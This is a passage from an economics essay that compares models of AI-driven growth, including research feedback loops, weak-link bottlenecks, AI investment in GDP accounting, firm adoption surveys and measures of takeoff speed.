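| --- | --- | --- |
| All general research | 0.53 | The acceleration fades |
| All production | 1 | Fast but steady growth |
| All software research | 1 | On the threshold |
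| A fifth of chip research | 1 | On the threshold |
| 13 percent of all work | 1 | On the threshold |
| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1.33 | Hyperbolic growth |

The second row is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's result that automating production alone can make growth very fast. The third row is the software-only loop, which is exactly at the threshold when r is 1. In the last row, the other three parts of the economy add 0.05 × 6.53, or 0.33, which takes the sum above the threshold.

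### Returns to chip research

A weight of 5 means that doubling the research effort on chips eventually makes them about 32 times as good. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades, while the research effort behind it grew by about 7 percent.

Future returns could be much lower. Chipmakers benefited from better lasers, chemicals and design software that other industries helped to develop, so dividing progress in chips by growth in chip research credits chip researchers with other people's discoveries. The same kind of division greatly overstated the returns for Stockfish. Transistors also can't shrink forever.

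| Returns to chip research | Automation needed everywhere | Sum with all software research and 5 percent of everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 13% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 22% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
| 0 | 40% | 1.08 |

The 13 percent figure therefore depends heavily on chips, but the result in the last column depends mostly on software. Eth and Davidson's range for the returns to software research is 0.5 to 2. Lowering the returns from 1 to 0.5 reduces the last column's top entry from 1.33 to 0.83, and the acceleration fades. Raising them to 2 increases that entry to 2.33.

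The chip loop may also be strong but slow. The condition includes how much chips eventually improve but not how long that takes, which could be years if the new designs need new factories.

### Why crossing the threshold may change little at first

Davidson and colleagues simulated a scenario in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else, using recent trends in AI progress to set the model's parameters. The simulation reached a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years, not counting the time it would take to automate software research.

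A sum above one only means that growth speeds up. How soon it becomes fast depends on how fast it is to begin with and how strongly it feeds on itself. Take a single technology whose growth rate rises by e percent each time the technology improves by 1 percent. The time until it becomes infinite is:

time = 1 ÷ (e × starting growth rate)

| e | Starting at 2% a year | Starting at 20% a year | Starting at 100% a year |
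| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1,000 years | 100 years | 20 years |
| 0.33 | 150 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 50 years | 5 years | 1 year |

The growth rate doubles in half that time. With an e of 0.33, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would need 75 years to reach 4 percent growth, and people living through the first few decades would hardly notice the acceleration. AI starts from much faster growth, since its algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. This is probably a large part of why the simulation takes only six years, even though its sum is just 1.33.

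The threshold also assumes that AI's share of the work stays important as AI labour becomes abundant. Jones and Tonetti's model mostly covers the case where that share becomes less important.

### Past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, begin by asking how much of past US growth came from automation. If a firm replaces a clerk with a machine on the day the two cost the same, its costs don't change that day, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine improves every year while the clerk mostly doesn't.

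They write this as:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the numbers are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines became better at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. The baseline, which covers people's own improvement and everything else, was close to zero. (This isn't as bleak as it seems, since the official figures have already removed the gains from education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950.)

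They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as they really did, but firms had used them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have become so cheap at these tasks that their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have made little difference. For single industries, with the set of tasks frozen in 1987, TFP growth would have been 57 percent lower in car manufacturing, 50 percent lower in retail and software, and 20 percent lower in computer manufacturing.

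Nobody has official data on the share of tasks that machines perform, so these results rely on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in each decade. For private business, the estimated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but this wouldn't reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

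The answer also depends on what counts as automation. Automation contributes zero if we count only the moment a task switches from people to machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The January version of their paper found that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth.

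### Why tasks that stay human hold output back

Jones and Tonetti call bottlenecks "weak links" and treat every task as essential. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by:

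(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software (2% of output) | Gain from infinite cognitive labour (a third of output) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | just under 20% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | about 240% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The 2 percent for software is a poor guide to the effect of AI that writes software, since much of the new software would do work that people do now. The cognitive labour column is more informative, but it is calculated as if everyone who used to do cognitive work stayed idle. If all the resources used for cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would have 50 percent more resources. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be nearly 80 percent instead of just under 20. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the gain might start near the lower figure and rise over time.

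Jones and Tonetti offer computers as evidence that weak links matter. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. We would expect this if extra computing power is a poor substitute for everything else. If the elasticity were above one, customers would have bought so much more computing as it got cheaper that its share would have risen.

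Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour also support a low value for the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that favours 0.3 and more recent studies that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to high wages by handing more tasks to machines. Their argument is convincing for the past, but a general AI worker could take on new tasks much more easily than a combine harvester can. The effect of weak links will therefore depend more than before on how quickly AI takes over new tasks.

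### The slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which research improves the machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and higher output funds more research, a loop they call a flywheel. They run the model under two sets of assumptions: one continues the historical trends of the whole business sector, and the other has machines everywhere improving as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing.

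| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' lead in yearly improvement over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks that machines take over each year, at first | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth | 2% now, 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2040, compared with the old trend | about 3% higher | about 2.4 times |
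| Income in 2060, compared with the old trend | 13% higher | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The January version used only the first set of assumptions and projected output 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. People still cite those figures, but the March version lowered them. Jones and Tonetti describe both versions as preliminary, so the numbers may change again.

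They also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Under the first set of assumptions, incomes follow almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years. A long period of modest growth would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion is impossible.

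In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) explains the delay by saying that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even as they delay its benefits. An AI system that excels only at software engineering might add little to output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

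### Where the two models disagree

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement largely to weak links. Davidson and colleagues' condition uses fixed shares, which is reasonable if the elasticity of substitution is one. If it is below one, AI's share of costs falls as AI labour becomes abundant, and further AI labour matters less.

Suppose AI accounts for half of costs and then becomes ten times as abundant relative to human labour, without taking on any new tasks. Its share of costs falls from 50 percent to 44 percent if the elasticity is 0.9, 9 percent if it is 0.5, and less than half a percent if it is 0.3. This decline could soon bring a sum that started above one below it.

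Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Each new task raises AI's share again, so the outcome depends on whether AI moves on to new tasks faster than it becomes abundant at old ones. Jones and Tonetti accept the principle, since their flywheel eventually produces an explosion unless some essential tasks always need people. Substitution between tasks therefore explains why bottlenecks can delay an explosion, and the pace of automation largely determines how long the delay lasts.

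Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of their flywheel, which leads to an explosion if it is greater than one:

strength ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the business case, the strength is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under one. Raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 2 percent a year, or modestly increasing the elasticity, would bring it to about 1.1. The model famous for predicting a slow acceleration is therefore very close to the threshold for an explosion. In the computer case, the strength is about 2, but output still takes some 40 years to become infinite because weak links delay the explosion.

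At the automation rates Jones and Tonetti use, machines would take over half of the remaining human tasks in about 40 years (at 1.7 percent a year) or 17 years (at 4 percent). Davidson and colleagues' simulation instead starts with AI already doing all of one kind of research. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads has risen far faster than either rate. That rise supports assuming rapid automation in software research, but not across the economy, where AI would also have to do physical work and employers would have to adopt it.

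Bayesian Investor also disagrees with Jones on this point in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicting growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. The post says growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, which is higher than in the March version of Jones's paper, so the paper may have changed again.

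The two models also differ on the returns to research. Jones and Tonetti have a single stock of ideas with an r of a third, but those ideas help machines much more than people. Doubling all research eventually makes machines about 2.6 times as productive in the business case and ten times as productive in the computer case. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the same doubling makes chips 32 times as good and software twice as efficient, so each chip supports 64 times as much AI labour. Part of the difference is reasonable, because Jones and Tonetti's machines include trucks and ovens as well as chips. But if the weight of 5 on chip research is too high, the acceleration should be slower than Davidson and colleagues expect, even if weak links don't matter.

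Neither headline number is a good forecast. The estimate of 13 percent by 2060 assumes that AI will automate work no faster than tractors and spreadsheets did, which already looks too slow for programming. The six-year estimate requires AI's progress in software to spread to chip factories, laboratories and ordinary businesses with very little delay. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect an outcome between them. That range includes everything from a barely noticeable acceleration to growth near 10 percent by 2040.

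### Economic feedback loops

Both models include an economic feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes such loops at two scales, where output can mean either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. A company that releases a better model earns more, buys more chips and data, and uses them to train an even better model. This can happen even if AI has no visible effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such loops already operate within AI companies, and expect loops through the whole economy to be slower.

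Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration adds up the strength of three loops:

- the software feedback loop
- a training loop, in which better AI brings in more money for training chips and data
- a research loop, in which the money buys chips to run experiments and AI researchers, which then find better algorithms

The acceleration sustains itself if the total is greater than one. The software loop can therefore contribute to an acceleration even if it is too weak to sustain one on its own.

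Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating this total to future work, but the figures they collect allow a rough estimate for a single company. Dividing their estimate of 9 percent per point of capability by the threshold of 15 percent gives the software loop a strength of 0.6.

For the training loop, they report that each year AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled, computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Computing power and efficiency together grew about 13-fold a year. If revenue depended only on those two, 1 percent more training chips would raise revenue by about 0.4 percent. The research loop is weaker, at about 0.3 percent, because chips account for only around two-thirds of research costs.

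| Loop | If AI has made researchers 4 times as productive | If the gain is 1.4 to 2 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 0.6 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Training | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Research | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.8–1.0 |

The money loops could therefore matter as much as the software loop, and they make a self-sustaining acceleration at one company look more plausible than the software loop alone does. But the calculation probably overstates their effect. Some revenue growth comes from hiring salespeople and from customers finding new uses for models they already have. If several AI companies expanded at once, they would also bid up the price of chips, so each extra dollar would buy fewer.

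Revenue also only loosely determines spending, because AI companies pay for most of their expansion with investors' money. A promising new model can attract billions in investment before it earns any revenue, which speeds up the loop. If investors lose confidence, a company may have to cut research even while its revenue is rising.

The size of the economy eventually limits a company's loop. If a company earned $50 billion a year and its revenue tripled every year, it would take in more than the world's output, currently around $100 trillion, within seven years. Long before then, its customers could only afford to keep spending more if AI was making them richer. Cunningham and colleagues mention a forthcoming paper by Basil Halperin on this problem, which they describe as running out of GDP. Fast progress financed by revenue can therefore start without much economic growth, but it can't continue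 for long without it.

### Dividing the growth into shares

When research and deployment reinforce each other, there may be no single answer to how much growth each one caused. Suppose AI does 14 percent of the work everywhere. The sum in Davidson and colleagues' condition is then 1.05, just enough for hyperbolic growth. If AI were removed from just one area, the sum would fall to 0.91 for production, 0.91 for software research, 0.98 for general research, or 0.35 for chip research, and in each case the acceleration would fade. Since the acceleration needs AI in all four areas, one could credit all of it to any one of them.

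Jones and Tonetti's account of the past has the same property. Stopping machines from taking on new tasks after 1950 would have removed at least 87 percent of TFP growth. Under their formula, TFP growth would have disappeared altogether if research and other sources of progress had stopped improving machines relative to people. Firms would also have had little reason to automate new tasks in that case. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent, so neither is comparable with Epoch AI's estimate that research supplied a fifth of labour productivity growth.

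The effect of a little more AI in each place is still well defined. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, automating another 1 percent of chip research adds 0.05 to the sum, while automating another 1 percent of production adds 0.01. One percent of production is also far more work than 1 percent of chip research. A government or company that wanted faster growth would therefore gain much more from putting the same number of AI workers into chip research than into production, provided that factories could keep up with the new designs.

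## Where has AI's contribution to growth come from so far?

AI's clearest effect on US growth so far has come from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. Building these adds to output whether or not the finished systems prove useful. This spending counts as neither research nor deployment, because AI isn't doing the work. Reports on AI and growth often combine it with productivity gains in firms that use AI and with gains from faster research.

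| | How it enters measured output | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building data centres | As investment, minus imported equipment | While the building goes on |
| Using AI at work | As more output from the same workers and machines | Once firms produce more |
| Doing research with AI | The research budget counts as investment, and the benefits appear later as higher productivity | The budget at once, the benefits often years later |

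### Spending on data centres and chips

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending, so they have to subtract imports, which foreigners produced. ColoradoBiz quotes an example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If a US shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

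The same rule applies to a data centre. If a company building one spends $70 million on imported servers and $30 million on American builders and engineers, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $70 million, so GDP rises by $30 million.

Subtracting imports only removes spending that statisticians have already counted as investment, so the imported servers have no direct effect on GDP. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* misreads this subtraction when it concludes that AI investment is holding growth back. It reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, but most of those imports wouldn't have happened without the investment.

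No line in the national accounts covers AI, so economists have to choose which categories to include. In July 2026, three economists at the Federal Reserve Board published one of the more careful attempts. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. They scale the imports down, because some imported computers go to consumers. Leaving out a small correction, each category's contribution is:

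contribution to growth = category's share of GDP × category's annual growth rate

If spending on computers is 1 percent of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 50 percent, it adds half a percentage point to growth before imports are subtracted. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports results for two recent quarters that show how much imports matter.

| Percentage points, annual rate | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
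| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GDP growth | 0.2 | 2.1 |

These net figures could be too high because they include all software and power investment, much of which has nothing to do with AI, and do not subtract imports of networking, electrical and cooling equipment. According to Axios, computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports, which rose from 15 percent of all US imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025. The figures could also be too low because they leave out investment in communication equipment, some of which goes into data centres.

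US GDP grew faster in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An earlier estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), was 3.4 percent, with investment in information processing equipment growing at a rate of 37.4 percent.

Yet AI equipment may have added very little to that growth. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation excludes American workers' construction of data centres and power stations, so the full contribution was probably somewhat larger.

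### Why published estimates range from zero to 92 percent

Gizmodo collects claims about AI's contribution to growth in 2025 that seem impossible to reconcile. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39 percent of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the whole year.

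Much of the gap comes from imports. Furman's categories include imported equipment at its full price. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report that spending on computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. They conclude that the boom greatly increased demand but added much less to GDP once imports are subtracted. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, also does not subtract imports when he estimates that technology investment accounted for 50 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

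Estimates also depend on which categories are counted. Wells (2026) explains in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that the St. Louis Fed's count includes research and development alongside equipment, software and data centres. A drug company's laboratory budget would therefore count as "AI-related" investment.

The estimates are even less stable as shares of growth, so percentage points are a better guide. A net contribution of 0.14 percentage points was most of the growth in the last quarter of 2025, when the economy barely grew, but would have been only 3 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate from the consultancy Pantheon that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Together with the Federal Reserve figures, this suggests that AI investment has added a few tenths of a point to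 annual growth, with large swings from quarter to quarter.

Even the net figure doesn't measure how much slower the economy would have grown without AI, because the builders and electricians might have worked on something else. Dean Baker argues in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* that AI is drawing resources away from other investment. He notes that construction outside data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that computer prices rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026 after falling for decades. But he also thinks that rising share prices, driven largely by AI, have encouraged richer households to spend more. The accounting calculations leave out both effects.

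Investment spending also adds directly to growth only while it rises. Fortune cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies will invest about $646 billion in 2026, or 2 percent of US GDP. If they invested the same amount in 2027, that spending would add nothing directly to growth that year, though the equipment could still raise output if people used it well. Imported chips add nothing to GDP when they arrive, but they become part of the US capital stock once companies install them, so they can add to later growth.

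### How the use of AI enters GDP

When a business buys AI services, statisticians treat them as an intermediate good, like the flour that a bakery buys. Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $1 million a year and its own sales don't change. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by about $1 million, the law firm's falls by $1 million, and the total stays the same. If the AI instead helps the law firm do $1.5 million of extra work, GDP rises by $1.5 million.

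Sales to consumers, governments and foreign customers, by contrast, count as final output. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. This seems plausible if much of the output goes to those buyers. If most of it goes to American businesses, the gain depends on how much more those businesses produce.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) argues that this treatment hides how fast AI production is growing. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing power rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. They adjust for quality using the falling price of AI systems that reach a given test score, and find that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

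That adjustment measures how much more AI a dollar buys, which may be very different from how much more value the buyer gets. A company that can suddenly afford sixteen times as many AI-written reports probably won't get sixteen times the benefit. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how closely test scores track economic value. Statistics agencies may well understate AI's contribution, but the 2,000 percent growth figure is a poor guide to how much they understate it.

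### Surveys of firms and workers

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Minneapolis Fed, 2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. This figure counts all firms equally, and larger firms generally use AI more, so it understates the share of the economy that AI reaches. Use was already more common among workers in August 2025, when 37 percent used generative AI (Rubinton and Patro, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, 2026).

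Neither figure measures how much people use AI, so a firm where one employee asked a chatbot to improve an email counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week on average. More than 80 percent of firms reported that AI had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

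An executive may not notice a small improvement, and few firms could separate AI's effect from everything else that changed over three years. But the answers fit a simple calculation. If 37 percent of workers use AI for an hour and a half of a 40-hour week, AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of all working hours. Even if AI doubled output in those hours, total output would rise by only 1.4 percent over several years. If it raised output in those hours by a quarter, the total gain would be about 0.35 percent. Programmers probably use AI much more than executives do, so the true share of hours could be several times higher.

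McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. AI may still have raised productivity, because competition can lead companies to pass the gains to customers as lower prices. The survey relies on companies' own reports, and McKinsey probably has little reason to understate the benefits of AI because it sells advice on adopting it.

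### Productivity across the economy

Controlled studies have found much larger gains in particular jobs. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) cites one in which an AI assistant helped customer service workers resolve 14 percent more problems an hour. Novices and less skilled workers gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. It also cites a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers on complicated tasks. Researchers tend to study jobs where AI seems likely to help, so we can't apply their results to the whole economy.

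If such gains were spreading widely, productivity should be rising faster in the industries most exposed to AI. Soto and colleagues compare three groups, with information, finance and professional services in the most exposed group and construction, utilities, transport and hospitality in the least exposed. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady, so the gap isn't good evidence of an AI effect.

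Sytsma divides US labour productivity growth into its sources and compares the 2010s with the period since 2023. The contribution from capital deepening rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and the contribution from workers' skills and experience rose from 0.2 to 0.4 points. TFP growth improved only modestly. This is roughly what we would expect if companies were buying a lot of new equipment but had not yet learned to use it well.

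But 0.9 points is close to the average contribution of capital deepening since 1987, so the increase partly reflects how weak investment was in the 2010s. Sytsma calls the comparison purely descriptive. It can't show how much of the additional capital was for AI, or whether the change in workers' skills was related to AI.

Productivity statistics can also miss the early benefits of a new technology. If a firm moves five of its 100 employees from serving customers to reorganising its work around AI, its measured output may fall by about 5 percent, even though those five are building something valuable. If the new system works, output later rises with no new investment on record, so productivity seems to jump. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures therefore don't prove that AI has failed, but they would look just as weak if the firm's project were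 a waste of time.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software is probably the best place to look for early gains, because programmers use AI heavily and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

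The most natural explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what the program should do, test it, review the changes and persuade people to use it. A bottleneck model gives a rough idea of what the numbers imply. Suppose a release requires both coding and other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and the other work stays fixed. If coding makes up a share s of the cost:

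increase in releases = 1 ÷ (s ÷ 2.8 + 1 − s)

The 2.8 represents a 180 percent increase in coding. The formula gives the observed 1.3 if coding makes up about 36 percent of the cost. With that share, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. This is only an illustration, because the elasticity is an assumption and 180 percent is the top of the range. But it shows that both results can be right even if AI's code is useful.

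Releases aren't a perfect measure of output either. Developers might put more improvements into each release, which would make 30 percent too low. Or they might release more programs that few people want, and the weak response in downloads suggests some of this is happening. Either way, the increase in code is probably several times larger than AI's contribution to output.

AI research has similar bottlenecks, so the large increases in code that AI companies report probably also overstate how much faster their research has become.

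### Computing power for research and for customers

Companies that develop AI can use their chips for research or to run models for customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Korinek and McKelvey assume a roughly equal split for the whole US industry, but they rely on anecdotal evidence because companies publish so little. If they are right, about $110 billion of computing power went to AI research in 2025, equal to about a tenth of what US businesses spend on all research.

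Most research computing power runs experiments that people have designed or trains the next model, and neither is AI labour. A chip that trains a model is more like laboratory equipment than a researcher. Heavy use of computing power for research therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI's contribution so far has gone mainly into research. To compare AI's work in research with its work elsewhere, we would need to know how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research tasks.

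Only one public figure comes close to measuring the split between research and deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started below 1 percent. If it was also below 1 percent in 2024, OpenAI used less than $50 million worth of computing power that year to run coding agents for its own research, compared with about $2 billion worth to run models for customers. Nearly all of its models' work would then have been for customers.

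The share in mid-2026 is much less clear. A hundredfold increase could have raised it from 0.05 to 5 percent, or from 0.5 to 50 percent. At 5 percent, coding agents would still use only a small part of the research budget. At 50 percent, OpenAI could be using as much AI labour for its own research as it sells to customers, depending on how it now divides its chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI among the biggest unknowns in the field, and calls on companies to publish it.

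Customers do research with AI too. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks of different occupations. In its first edition, in early 2025, about 37 percent of conversations concerned computing and mathematical tasks, and about 6 percent concerned the physical, life and social sciences. These categories don't show how much use went to formal research, because most programming isn't research and some of the science conversations were probably students asking for homework help. Outside software, the share was probably small. Conversation counts have become even less informative with the later use of coding agents, which can work for hours on one request.

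### What revenue adds

Revenue is better evidence of AI's value than the number of conversations, because a business is unlikely to keep paying for something it finds useless. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). A source told Reuters (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

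Almost all of this money comes from people using AI for their own purposes, most of which are probably not formal research. Revenue therefore supports the view that deployment has produced more value than research so far. That revenue is still small compared with US output of about $31 trillion a year. Anthropic's $65 billion would be about 0.2 percent of that, and some of its customers are in other countries.

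Revenue can understate the benefit, since customers may gain far more than they pay, or overstate the effect on output, since businesses are still experimenting and may cancel services that don't work. It also can't be compared directly with the value of AI companies' own research, because they don't sell that research. In 2024, OpenAI's research and training used computing power worth almost as much as its annualised revenue. A company would spend that much only if it and its investors expected the research to pay off later.

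Research also takes much longer than deployment to show up in growth statistics. A drug candidate that AI helped to find in 2025 would still be in trials, and a new battery material might not yet have a factory to make it. The lack of a visible gain from AI-assisted science is therefore almost no evidence of how large that gain will be.

The gain would be hard to see even without the delay. If research contributes 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth, making all of it 10 percent faster would add only 0.04 to 0.08 points. TFP growth can change by far more than that from year to year.

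## How does the split change estimates of takeoff speed?

An acceleration that began in research would show up late and faintly in growth statistics. Two observers of the same AI takeoff could therefore disagree about its speed if one measured economic output and the other measured AI capabilities. The speed also depends on whether the research improves algorithms or hardware, because an AI company can start using a better algorithm within weeks, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

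### Measures of takeoff speed

In the older debate, takeoff meant the step from human-level AI to AI far beyond any person. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider a takeoff within days very unlikely, because training a leading model takes about three months and AI researchers would have limited chips. More recently, researchers have often measured the years before AI reaches human level instead.

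Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that takeoff counts as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than China's did in its best years. Steady growth of 30 percent a year, which economists call explosive, would also count as slow, because output would double in under three years but never in one.

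*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff by AI's capabilities instead. It defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. This measure doesn't depend on whether employers actually use the AI. "Readily" means that employers could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to replace everyone doing those tasks. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

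Other forecasters count how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, happen in a single year. Davidson and colleagues measure progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. It has grown about tenfold a year, with computing power growing roughly fourfold and algorithms improving threefold. At that pace, a thousandfold increase, which they treat as about the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes three years. If it happened in one year, that would count as three years of progress in one.

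Forecasts in these units can be misleading when they count only software. Algorithms supply less than half of the recent growth in effective compute, so if they improved ten times as fast as now while computing power grew at its usual rate, effective compute would grow about five times as fast.

### How one takeoff can be both fast and slow

Steady AI progress can produce a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. The online essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into AI's output and everything else. If AI's output multiplies every year from a tiny base, it has little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates.

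A reply to the essay, apparently by Christiano, covers the simple case in which AI can perfectly replace people. The result then depends on whether AI output grows faster or slower than about threefold a year. The table shows the reply's example, assuming the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Total output, compared with four years earlier | Takeoff |
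| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 3.1 times | Slow |
| 3-fold | 49% | 2.2 times | Slow |
| 4-fold | 33% | 1.7 times | Fast |
| 10-fold | 11% | 1.3 times | Fast |

None of these cases involves a sudden breakthrough. In the last row, AI produces only a ninth of world output at the start of the year it doubles the economy. If AI companies' revenue is a fair guide to AI's output, and that revenue somehow kept tripling each year until AI made up half the economy, takeoff would be close to the boundary between fast and slow.

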